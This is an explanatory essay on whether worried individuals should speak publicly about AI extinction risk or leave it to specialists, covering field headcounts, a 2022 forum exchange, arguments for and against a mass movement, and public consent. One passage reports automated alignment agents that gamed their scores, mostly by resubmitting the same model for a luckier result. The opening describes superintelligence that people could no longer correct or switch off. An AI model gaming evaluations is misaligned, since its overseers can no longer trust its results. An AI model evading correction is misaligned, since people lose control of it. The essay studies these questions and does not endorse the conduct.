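# Should individuals speak up about AI risk or leave it to specialists?

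## The question and where it came from

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. The main fear is superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Such a system might pursue aims that its makers never intended, and people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. Nobody could undo extinction or a permanent loss of control, which is the main way this risk differs from other troubles that people expect from AI, such as lost jobs or faked videos.

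People who share this fear disagree about who should act on it. Some would leave the work to a few full-time researchers and policy experts, and see little use in alarming anybody else. Others think companies and governments will not change course until many people know and care about the risk. The question also comes up in private life, since anyone who is gravely worried has to decide what to say when a friend asks about the risk.

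### Who the specialists are

In this debate, a specialist is someone who works on AI risk full time, in technical research, policy or government. Technical specialists look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment), test new models for dangerous abilities, and study how models work internally. Policy specialists draft rules, advise ministries and run campaigns.

Stephen McAleese published the most recent estimate of the whole field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in September 2025. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents did technical work and 500 did non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, though part of the rise is probably due to better counting, because he had since found more organisations. If the field has kept to the growth rates he fitted (21% a year for technical staff, about 30% for non-technical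 staff), the total is a little above 1,400 at the end of 2026.

These numbers are rough estimates. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. Several readers thought his estimates were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with his 30. Another noticed that he had revised all his figures for past years upward, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. His policy count is also somewhat inflated, because it includes the European AI Office and the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose staff spend much of their time on matters other than extinction.

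Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend on what counts as safety work. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She counted about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their workforce, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. McAleese's tables list only about 105 people at those companies. Even the higher counts are small compared with the number of people building the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts the number of researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000.

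Most specialists do not work on the central problem either. In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, who both work in AI safety, pointed out in a short post, *PSA*, that most of the field does indirect work such as evaluations, risk assessment and policy, and that very few people are trying to work out how to align a superintelligence. One researcher replied that, by his or her own definition, a few hundred people do direct alignment work, much of it on present-day models. Some specialists also speak to the public as part of their job. About 80 of the 500 people in McAleese's policy half belong to organisations he labels advocacy, including PauseAI, which holds protests, and ControlAI, which campaigns about extinction. So leaving the matter to specialists would not, by itself, keep it out of public discussion.

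AI safety developed outside the institutions that usually vouch for experts. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until quite recently. Much of the work now happens inside AI companies and at non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where funders, researchers and company staff often know each other socially. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder. A worried person outside that circle can't easily judge whether to trust the people doing the work.

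### The exchange of 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin" on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The post is a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One reader had questions about it but felt too intimidated to ask them, and guessed that others felt the same. So the reader opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, where anyone could ask basic questions without reading up first.

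One of the people who took up the offer wanted to know what to tell acquaintances they spoke to in person, but only briefly. They asked whether to play the worry down so as not to seem crazy, bring it up at every meeting so that people didn't forget, or say nothing to laypeople in case they passed on a garbled version. Another commenter asked what telling people was supposed to achieve. The asker replied that they were concerned about the ethics, and whether it was wrong to "doom speak" to strangers. They thought claiming to be fine would be a lie, but saying "mildly concerned" might be best if people were more receptive to it and ended up caring more.

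One reply asked why it should matter whether the people nearby, who have lives to live, care about AI risk at all. The commenter wrote that it makes sense to tell everybody about AIDS or groundwater pollution, because people who know will avoid unprotected sex or stop dumping used motor oil in the backyard. The commenter thought AI risk was more like nuclear war or gain-of-function research (laboratory work that gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily), where a few people work on the problem more or less full time. The commenter didn't object to recruiting more such people, but wrote that "telling your mother-in-law that the world is doomed isn't going to help". "A few people" was close to literally true at the time, since McAleese's estimate for that year was 400.

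The asker came back with five reasons for caring whether other people care:

1. Creating a superintelligence is a grab for power, and creating one in secret is a hostile act. People should have a say in their future, or at least some insight into it.
2. Nobody really knows yet what a superintelligence ought to do. An artist can voice hopes for the future as well as a machine-learning researcher can, and the field would gain from other disciplines.
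3. Politicians will care more when the public cares more, as with nuclear war. It would also be easier to talk developers out of building a superintelligence if a large part of humanity were pressing them not to.
4. If the people of a democratic country care about safety, other countries may see that country's AI projects as more reliable.
5. "I get bummed out when nobody knows what I'm talking about."

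Only some of the asker's reasons address the commenter's objection that telling ordinary people does nothing to reduce the danger. The points about politicians, developers and foreign governments do, but they are predictions, and the asker's only evidence for them is the comparison with nuclear war. The claim that people deserve a say would hold even if public knowledge did not change the odds. Being bummed out is a good reason to talk to a friend, but it doesn't give the friend a reason to do anything about AI.

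### Three questions in one

The two commenters partly talked past each other because they had three questions on the table and treated them as one.

The reply was mostly about who can reduce the risk. A person who learns how HIV spreads can act on the knowledge the same evening, but a person who learns about AI risk has no obvious equivalent without a connection to an AI company or a government. The asker did not really dispute that, but argued that ordinary people matter because they put pressure on those who can act directly.

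Even if only specialists can do the work, telling others about AI risk might help, because a listener might change careers, as the commenter allowed, or give money, or vote differently. A particular conversation could also achieve nothing, or put the listener off the subject for years, even if the public has a good deal of power over AI. Whether telling others helps depends on two things researchers can study: how messages affect the people who hear them, and whether officials and companies respond to public opinion.

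The asker began with the phrase "mildly concerned", which raises the question of what a speaker owes a listener. The reply didn't address this. Even someone certain that talk is useless may owe a friend a straight answer to a direct question. If talk does work, the speaker still has to decide whether a better result excuses giving a false impression. No survey or experiment can settle that, but experiments can show whether the milder wording has the effect that would tempt someone to use it.

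### Inside game and outside game

The asker and the commenter had in mind two ways of seeking change, which campaigners call the inside game and the outside game. The inside game means working within companies and governments, for example by taking a safety job at an AI company or helping a ministry draft a rule. The outside game means putting public pressure on them through protests, petitions and press campaigns. The line between them is blurry, since a campaigner who meets a legislator to talk about extinction is using an ordinary channel of government, but may be doing it for a campaign that also works through the press.

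The distinction between the inside and outside games is different from the one between specialists and everybody else. PauseAI's organisers are specialists who play the outside game full time, and a voter with an unrelated job can write privately to a representative. A chat with a friend is part of neither game unless the friend acts on it.

For most of its history, the AI safety field preferred to work quietly through insiders rather than appeal to the public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, its members believed that a small group of very clever people could solve the problem without outside help, and feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology they were warning about. That fear had some basis, since *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger, helped move the founders of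 OpenAI to start the company. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, credits the quiet approach with results including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the companies' models, and some of the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's 2024 AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

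The turn towards the public began in 2023. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, and PauseAI and ControlAI were founded that year. MIRI, which had treated persuading the public as a distraction for two decades, changed course soon afterwards. McAleese's tables show its research programme ending in 2024 and list it as an advocacy organisation from the same year. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares toured to promote it. In 2025 a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, one of them for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. The industry was organising too. That August a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more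 than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI, which made the old reliance on private access look weaker.

In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco. By then specialists were also arguing about publicity. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, complained that most policy organisations worried about respectability and acted as if persuasion were the hard part, when most laypeople and policymakers had never heard of extinction risk from AI. Alfour had devised ControlAI's plan for taking that message to institutions. By contrast, Charbel-Raphael (2026), who had done both public and behind-the-scenes work, argued that July in *The invisible side of AI governance* that press work, statements and open letters get most of the written attention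 because they are visible. He thought the field was neglecting the unseen work inside ministries and international bodies, where much of what had mattered so far took place.

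## The case for leaving it to specialists

Some people who would leave AI risk to specialists think that telling laypeople achieves nothing. Others make the stronger claim that it does damage, because an alarmed public will push governments towards bad policy or discredit the people doing useful work. The 2022 commenter who brought up the mother-in-law made only the weaker claim.

### Is it useless to tell people?

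The commenter mainly argued that laypeople can do nothing themselves to reduce AI risk. Another sceptic on LessWrong had parents who already understood the situation fairly well, but the sceptic still could not say what they should do about it.

The usual reply to leaving AI risk to specialists is that laypeople can press politicians and developers to act. The same sceptic found it hard to think of many plausible stories in which public pressure prevents disaster, but admitted knowing little about the area. A fallback reply is that specialists may one day know what to ask of the public, and by then it might be too late to start explaining the subject. That is a fair reason to explain it now, but a weaker reason to stir up public pressure before anyone knows what people should demand.

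A second argument is that the work needs rare skills, which people don't gain by hearing about the danger. But some who hear about it already have other useful skills. John Sherman, who had worked in television and video for decades, told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. He now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public. A sceptic could answer that this only produces more talk. The LessWrong sceptic also worried that if the field grew a hundredfold overnight, most newcomers might never find out which problems matter, and concluded that doubling each year is probably better than growing fivefold.

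Everyone who matters may already know about the problem. One commenter listed machine-learning researchers, investors, governments and the UN as well aware of it, and asked what a wider audience would add besides simplification and uncontrollable momentum. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post on the same forum, disputes this. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, only one mentions "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mention existential risk. The post also counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI safety.

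The estimate about policymakers is one person's guess, and an organisation can know about a danger without writing to the UN about it. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that everyone relevant has thought the matter through, but they aren't evidence that laypeople need to hear about it. If ministers haven't discussed the risk, the obvious remedy is for specialists to discuss it with them.

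### From useless to harmful

The stronger claim often starts from doubts about what the public would come to believe. One researcher thought mass outreach could at best create a delusion that happened to favour caution, and guessed that its overall effect would be bad. Another commenter wished AI risk could stay an uninspiring subject, so that officials might quietly consider "semi-sensible policies" without a movement like the one that turned environmentalists against nuclear power.

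One reply is that a layperson can have a sound reason for caution without following the technical arguments. If the best-informed people disagree about whether a technology will kill everyone, a layperson can reasonably want developers to wait, because an unnecessary delay is a smaller mistake than extinction. This reasoning depends on the layperson being told honestly how much experts disagree. It also depends on a delay lowering the risk, which is a policy question.

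### Leicht's argument against a movement

Anton Leicht makes the most developed version of the stronger claim in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI politics, published the essay in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. By building a movement, he means getting people to give AI safety weight when they vote or act, and then organising them into a constituency that presses policymakers. He thought the effort to build one was serious, well funded and likely to do more harm than good.

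His first objection is that useful policy requests keep changing and movements can't change with them. People join a movement for a vague idea and some specific demands, and they judge its progress by the demands. Dropping one can feel like betrayal, and arguments over changing course often end in splits. In AI policy, the right request depends on how good Chinese models are, which stage of training adds most to a model's abilities, and how much computing goes into running models rather than training them. By 2025, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around a legal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, would have been defending an unworkable demand. Leicht contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand. AI safety groups had mostly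 been asking for transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which are too small to rally anyone.

A reader of the essay disagreed about Brexit because much the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader with new demands. The reader thought this helped Leicht's case if anything, since demands that keep growing rarely make good policy. A better reply is that some campaigners have one large, lasting demand that nobody build superintelligence. New training methods don't make that demand obsolete, but they change which systems a ban would have to cover, so specialists would have to keep revising the details while the public held on to the aim.

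Leicht also thinks a movement would have no way to tell whether it was winning. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die on the roads, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Some apparent victories might even be setbacks, such as a company keeping its most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. He made a similar point in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (August 2026) about rules that add safeguards to released models but miss the more frightening scenarios. This is a real difficulty, but specialists can't measure the risk directly either. They do have more indirect evidence, and they can change their minds without having to persuade thousands of members.

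More popular causes could also capture the movement. Arguments about loss of control haven't won a mass following, so Leicht expects organisers to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies. Those causes are easier to turn into demands and could end up setting the movement's direction. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that meet a general wish for AI regulation but do little about catastrophic risk. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* cites as an early sign of this the spring 2026 bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data-centre construction, which left "safe" undefined.

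The main reply to the capture argument comes from the political organiser Alex McCoy, who told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape what it does. If so, people worried about extinction who stay away will have no part in the debate, and their absence won't keep it technical. Leicht's argument is strongest against a broad movement whose founders expect to steer it, and weaker against joining a debate that others have already started.

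Leicht also worries that organised support will discredit genuine support. He thought AI regulation already had authentic public backing, which had helped defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in the Senate in 2025. A politician who hears from 5,000 people assumes that many more voters feel the same way. If donors turn out to have recruited and trained those 5,000, the politician learns little about other voters and may start to discount people who would have called anyway. Campaigners call such manufactured support astroturf. Officials in the Trump administration were already tracking safety funders and dismissing input they could link to them. He wrote that opponents couldn't convincingly allege astroturfing in the Senate fight only because PauseAI's role was tiny compared with that of Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser.

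Supporters of a movement answer that a vote counts no matter who persuaded the voter. Leicht calls this reductive, because politicians care about what a small group reveals about the wider public mood. He is probably right about small groups, but his objection weakens as the group grows, because a politician can ignore 5,000 recruits more easily than a majority in the polls.

Leicht also expects the public to blame experts for what extremists do. Most people know so little about AI safety that its most visible members will define it for them, and protests get more coverage than policy papers. The field's opponents will use every misstep against it, and a policy institute that shares funders with protesters will find it hard to say that it has nothing to do with them. Leicht grants that research on environmental protest often finds a helpful radical flank effect, in which a movement's most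 extreme members raise support for its moderates. But he says this works only when people see the two groups as clearly separate, which he thinks is very unlikely in AI safety. There is still little evidence on extremists in this field, but it includes an attack in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Leicht wants a mix of narrow groups rather than a movement, with each group speaking for a real constituency on its own issue. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made headway with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Unions could do the same on work, and artists on copyright. A group with one issue is harder to capture, and if it embarrasses itself, the damage doesn't spread to safety researchers, because people don't think of it as a safety group. Such groups would still lend political strength from one policy fight to the next.

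The weakness of this plan is that an artists' group has no particular reason to use its influence to prevent extinction. It may help pass a law that both serves artists and reduces that risk, but when the two goals conflict it should side with its members. So the plan avoids capture partly by leaving catastrophic risk without a constituency of its own. Leicht seems not to expect one anyway. He told ChinaTalk that catastrophic risk was unlikely to become a major political issue, because the scenarios that would shake people into action are mostly ones that governments need to prevent. He also thought that even if people became aware of the risk, turning that awareness into good policy would be very hard.

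Leicht criticises the organised, funded effort, and little of his argument applies to a private person. When an angry reader accused him of telling people they had no right to an opinion about their children's future, he answered that democratic engagement with AI was clearly important and that he opposed only building it strategically. Someone who tells friends about AI risk because they are worried, without a script or funding, contributes to the authentic support he wants to protect.

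### Raising the alarm too early

Another argument for restraint is that warning the public too early could make later warnings easier to dismiss. In 2023, when leading scientists and company heads were warning about extinction, one member of the AI risk community worried that the message had caught on too soon. Suppose dangerous AI is still 20 or 30 years off. The public hears that everyone might die, politicians stake their reputations on the warning, and five years later AI has produced many benefits and some ordinary harms. When the danger does approach, people remember the scare of 2023 as a joke, and nobody can get them to listen again.

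Others in the discussion thought this unlikely. They said AI would keep doing new and impressive things even if it developed slowly, so people would see the subject growing in importance and wouldn't laugh at those who had raised it early. One sceptic answered that impressive progress could make matters worse, because people who use AI every day without harm may conclude that the pessimists tried to stop something wonderful.

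So far the early warnings have not become a joke. By August 2026 ChinaTalk's host and Leicht were discussing AI as a fast-growing national issue. But progress since 2023 has been fast, so this tells us little about how the warnings would be received if progress were slow. In any case, the 2023 warning advised speaking up, and telling people that nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, that it may well take more than a decade, and that some choices can't wait. Admitting that the date is unknown mostly avoids the risk to credibility that comes with predicting one. The later evidence on false alarms bears on how large that risk is.

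The LessWrong sceptic added that you can still speak later if keeping quiet turns out to be a mistake, but you can't make people forget what you've already told them. So anyone who is unsure whether to speak has some reason to wait.

People who work on AI risk have long feared that warning others about it could set off a race, because a listener may hear that AI will soon be enormously powerful and miss the part about danger.

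The value of waiting depends on having time left, as the sceptic acknowledged, and on the idea still being secret. Silence mattered a great deal in 2010, when a few hundred people might have kept the idea to themselves. After a bestseller, a national magazine article and a senator's speeches, one person's silence conceals very little. The argument for waiting still has some force against spreading a new, badly simplified version of the message, because a first impression is hard to correct.

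### Ngo's two communities

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two ways the AI safety community might develop. In one, it becomes the group that knows most about the newest models. Talented young researchers join because the interesting conversations happen there, as in the early days of computer hacking, and people learn by building things with the models. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent and reasonable people are ready to staff the institutions.

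In the other scenario, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most capable researchers, who are told they are "worse than Hitler", as a friend of his was. Members hesitate to pay for ChatGPT, exaggerate the dangers of current models to win support, and treat despair as proof of seriousness. They also obstruct some of the most valuable alignment research, much as environmentalists have obstructed nuclear power. The resulting laws are full of loopholes because the movement cares more about making a statement than about the details.

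A reader replied that one could just as easily swap the labels. The experts might make steady progress on narrow topics but run out of time, and draw more talent into building AI. The protesters might assemble a broad coalition, make the subject central to national and international politics, and win huge sums for safer technology, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo agreed that he was appealing to intuition. He said he too would like AI development to go more slowly, and that his message was "please consider how to have positive effects on community culture", not that people should stop campaigning for a pause. Other readers thought people had turned to campaigning because they believed little time was left, not because they had given up on technical work, as he suggested.

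So Ngo's contrast is a warning about how campaigners behave, but it isn't evidence that campaigning tends to produce the second community. Even his good outcome needs the public to demand regulation, and he doesn't say how the public comes to want it. He wasn't content with quiet influence either. Transformer describes a survey from about 2024 of 17 AI safety experts, in which he criticised the field for putting fundraising and back-room deals ahead of its public image. He said an outsider would struggle to tell its stated motives from a deliberate pursuit of power.

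### Can the specialists do the job?

All these arguments rely on specialists reducing the risk if others leave the work to them. In 2022 there were a few hundred such specialists. By 2026 AI systems could do part of the work, which changes the role of human specialists.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The project came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, devised a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. The score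 was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so raising a model from 40% to 70% on a test counted as half. The researchers kept one further test hidden to check that the agents had changed the model's behaviour and had not just learned to pass the other tests.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents did equally well when they started from a human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

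The contest favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents could also help align a more advanced model than the one they ran on. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score.

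All of this concerned failures that researchers already know how to measure. Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that models were poor at it. The study gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and almost none of the others beat guessing by more than chance could explain. Other human researchers matched an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger test, covered AI research in general. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models rated the models' proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success.

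Baig and colleagues got the human figure of 77% by keeping only pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly, after discussion with a colleague, and had scored the two at least two points apart out of five. Before discussion, and with all levels of confidence included, these experienced researchers agreed on which safety proposal was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements came from misreading, and others from real differences over which techniques would work. One reader of the study doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

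Alignment research depends heavily on judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a plan to automate the research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Researchers can't test a superintelligence by releasing it and watching whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply together. If the results share a hidden flaw, a hundred of them may be little better evidence than one. Training AI agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes the reviewers notice. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but a company might release a dangerous AI system before anyone finds them.

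These findings partly support the 2022 commenter. If a company can run AI agents for $4 an hour, the number of human researchers matters less for well-measured problems, and the remaining human work is rarer and harder. That work consists of inventing tests for failures nobody has seen yet and deciding whether the evidence is good enough to trust. Very few people can do it, and talking to relatives about AI won't increase their number.

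But the claim that only these few people matter now looks weaker. Their judgement is shaky on the questions they can't hand over, and they usually don't decide what happens next. A safety researcher can report that the evidence is inconclusive, and the company's leaders can still release the model unless a law or other pressure stops them. How much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable is also not a technical question, which supports the asker's view that people should have a say. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than AI's abilities, because the hardest failures may show up only in long and expensive experiments. In that case specialists will need more time, and they depend on companies and governments to give it to them.

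## The case for telling everyone plainly

If specialists need more time, somebody has to persuade companies and governments to give it to them. Many people who want to warn the general public start with this argument, but they also think that few people are doing the warning, that everyone whose life is at stake deserves a say, and that listeners respond better to a blunt warning than a cautious one. Someone can accept one of these arguments without accepting the others. A person who expects a public campaign to change nothing may still believe that people have a right to know what might happen to them, and a person who thinks bluntness works might want to be blunt only with ministers.

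### Running out of time

MIRI made some sacrifice in acting on the argument from time, because it had been a research organisation for most of its history. By the end of 2020, Soares had conceded that its latest research programme had "largely failed". In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would now probably come before research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had become gloomier about alignment and more hopeful about politics. It thought most of the field was not working on the central difficulty, and OpenAI's newest models were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person). The public reaction had also surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky's article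 was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

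In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It wanted major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and feared that legislators would compromise until any such law was ineffective unless they really believed that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In this plan, ordinary people also need to hear the warning because elected officials want to please their constituents.

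The argument is that alignment research won't finish in time, that governments could stop or slow development, and that they won't do so unless the public presses them. One reader of MIRI's update disputed the first claim, guessing that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with the same background assumptions, so slow progress was weak evidence that the problem would stay unsolved. Another worried that if alignment research seemed to go well, whether or not the progress was real, people would stop believing MIRI's other warnings. The success of AI agents in reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour is the sort of result this reader had in mind, since a layperson can't tell how relevant it is to superintelligence.

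Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disputed the third step in a footnote to the announcement. She expected more from technical arguments made to government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies than from philosophical arguments made to the public. The third step does look like the weakest, because several of MIRI's own encouraging examples involved officials who took the danger seriously when somebody explained it to them, without pressure from voters.

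The case that time is short has become easier to make. An Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Days later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* included his warning and one from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who thought Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. About 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

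But a very short deadline is a problem for campaigners as well as researchers. If Hinton is right, there may not be time to win over the public, elect sympathetic politicians and negotiate a treaty. In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Soares replied that international agreements often come together quickly in a crisis. He thought the United States and China could do enough by themselves if they tracked advanced chips the way governments track the material for nuclear weapons. If so, public warnings now would prepare for a moment when leaders suddenly want to act. The argument from time is most convincing if several years are left, which may be enough time for politics but not for alignment.

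### A neglected job

Holly Elmore, who came to AI risk from animal advocacy, argued in 2023 that the field was using only half of the available methods. She thought it had learned to work quietly with insiders when talk of extinction sounded like science fiction and nothing else was possible. In her view, ChatGPT had made public advocacy possible, but the field had not yet changed its habits. In an August 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence, and 82% wanted development to go slowly and deliberately.

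Her model was the animal advocacy movement, which she had come from. The Humane League asks food companies for welfare pledges and also holds protests. A more radical group, Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a farm at night to film the animals and take some away. A company is more willing to sign a pledge when refusing could lead to something worse. AI safety had plenty of people making polite requests, but hardly anyone putting on the pressure that would make agreeing to them look like the easy option.

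Elmore also answered the claim that the work needs rare skills. Organising a protest takes different skills from alignment research, she argued, so campaigners needn't come from the laboratories, and she hadn't worked on AI safety herself until there was a pause to campaign for. She thought campaigners should show what people wanted from a law and didn't have to settle its details. That partly answers Leicht's complaint that movements can't keep their demands up to date, although legislators would still need somebody to tell them which details matter. She worried most about party politics. If Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. She accepted that risk because she expected AI to become partisan anyway.

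A 2025 count found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, the ratio of about 3.6 to one mentioned earlier. It relied on job titles from public websites and LinkedIn, and left out government employees, most professors and everyone in technical alignment. The argument based on this count is that AI policy research helps only through the people who carry it to decision-makers, so each extra researcher adds little while those people are few. By analogy, if a thousand builders have a year to fill a large plot with houses, it makes sense for one to be a surveyor, but if there are only two builders, both should be putting up walls.

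The count is better evidence for lobbying than for telling everyone. The advocates counted are mostly people with titles such as government relations associate or communications director, and the author wanted more of them talking to politicians in Washington. The author ran an advocacy group that was short of money, so had an obvious interest in the conclusion. A shortage of advocates also doesn't show that more of them would help, since people neglect work that achieves nothing too.

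Public warnings about AI are less neglected than they were in 2023. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* lists early-2026 donations of $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from another donor. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had publicly agreed that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. The weekly bulletin *AI #185* described people finally admitting to such fears in a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next.

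With so many prominent people speaking, one more public voice adds less, but that isn't necessarily true among friends. MIRI (2025) had the impression that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they already trust, and many people have never heard anyone they know bring it up.

### A say for the people at risk

The asker's first reason in 2022 was that people should have a say in their own future. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) made that argument more fully, against the scholarly field that studies human extinction. The field's main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from billionaires. Its founding ideas were also unusual. Under Bostrom's early definition, anything that stops humanity from reaching technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, even if people live sustainably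 and fairly for a billion years without major new technology.

Cremer and Kemp argue that people's values affect how much danger they will accept. Someone who regards stagnation as a catastrophe has a strong reason to build advanced AI despite the risk, while someone content with a billion quiet years has almost none. Their example is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommends research on aligning it rather than delaying or stopping it. No experiment can settle that choice. Because thoughtful people disagree about what makes a future good, Cremer and Kemp think it is "highly risky" to give a tiny minority privileged influence over humanity's fate, and they want a much wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking.

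They agree that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction. The open question is how much risk of it people would accept in return for cures, wealth or an advantage over a rival country.

Under the argument from consent, campaigners also have to tell people about the possible benefits and the disagreement among experts, and accept the result if a well-informed public chooses to go ahead. Cremer and Kemp also warn of a "stomp reflex", in which governments use a frightening threat to take emergency powers. They point out that the fear of sudden nuclear war left one person, the American president, able to order a launch. A campaign that scared people into accepting whatever it proposed would not give them the kind of say that Cremer and Kemp have in mind.

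In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". Its website lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition with the same text by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and public figures from the left and right, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

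Companies are currently allowed to build a superintelligence unless somebody stops them. Under the *Statement*, they could not begin until the public agreed, and a public that had never heard of the idea would count as not having agreed. Supporters who only wanted to keep the ban in place would therefore gain nothing from keeping people informed, but the companies would have a strong reason to advertise.

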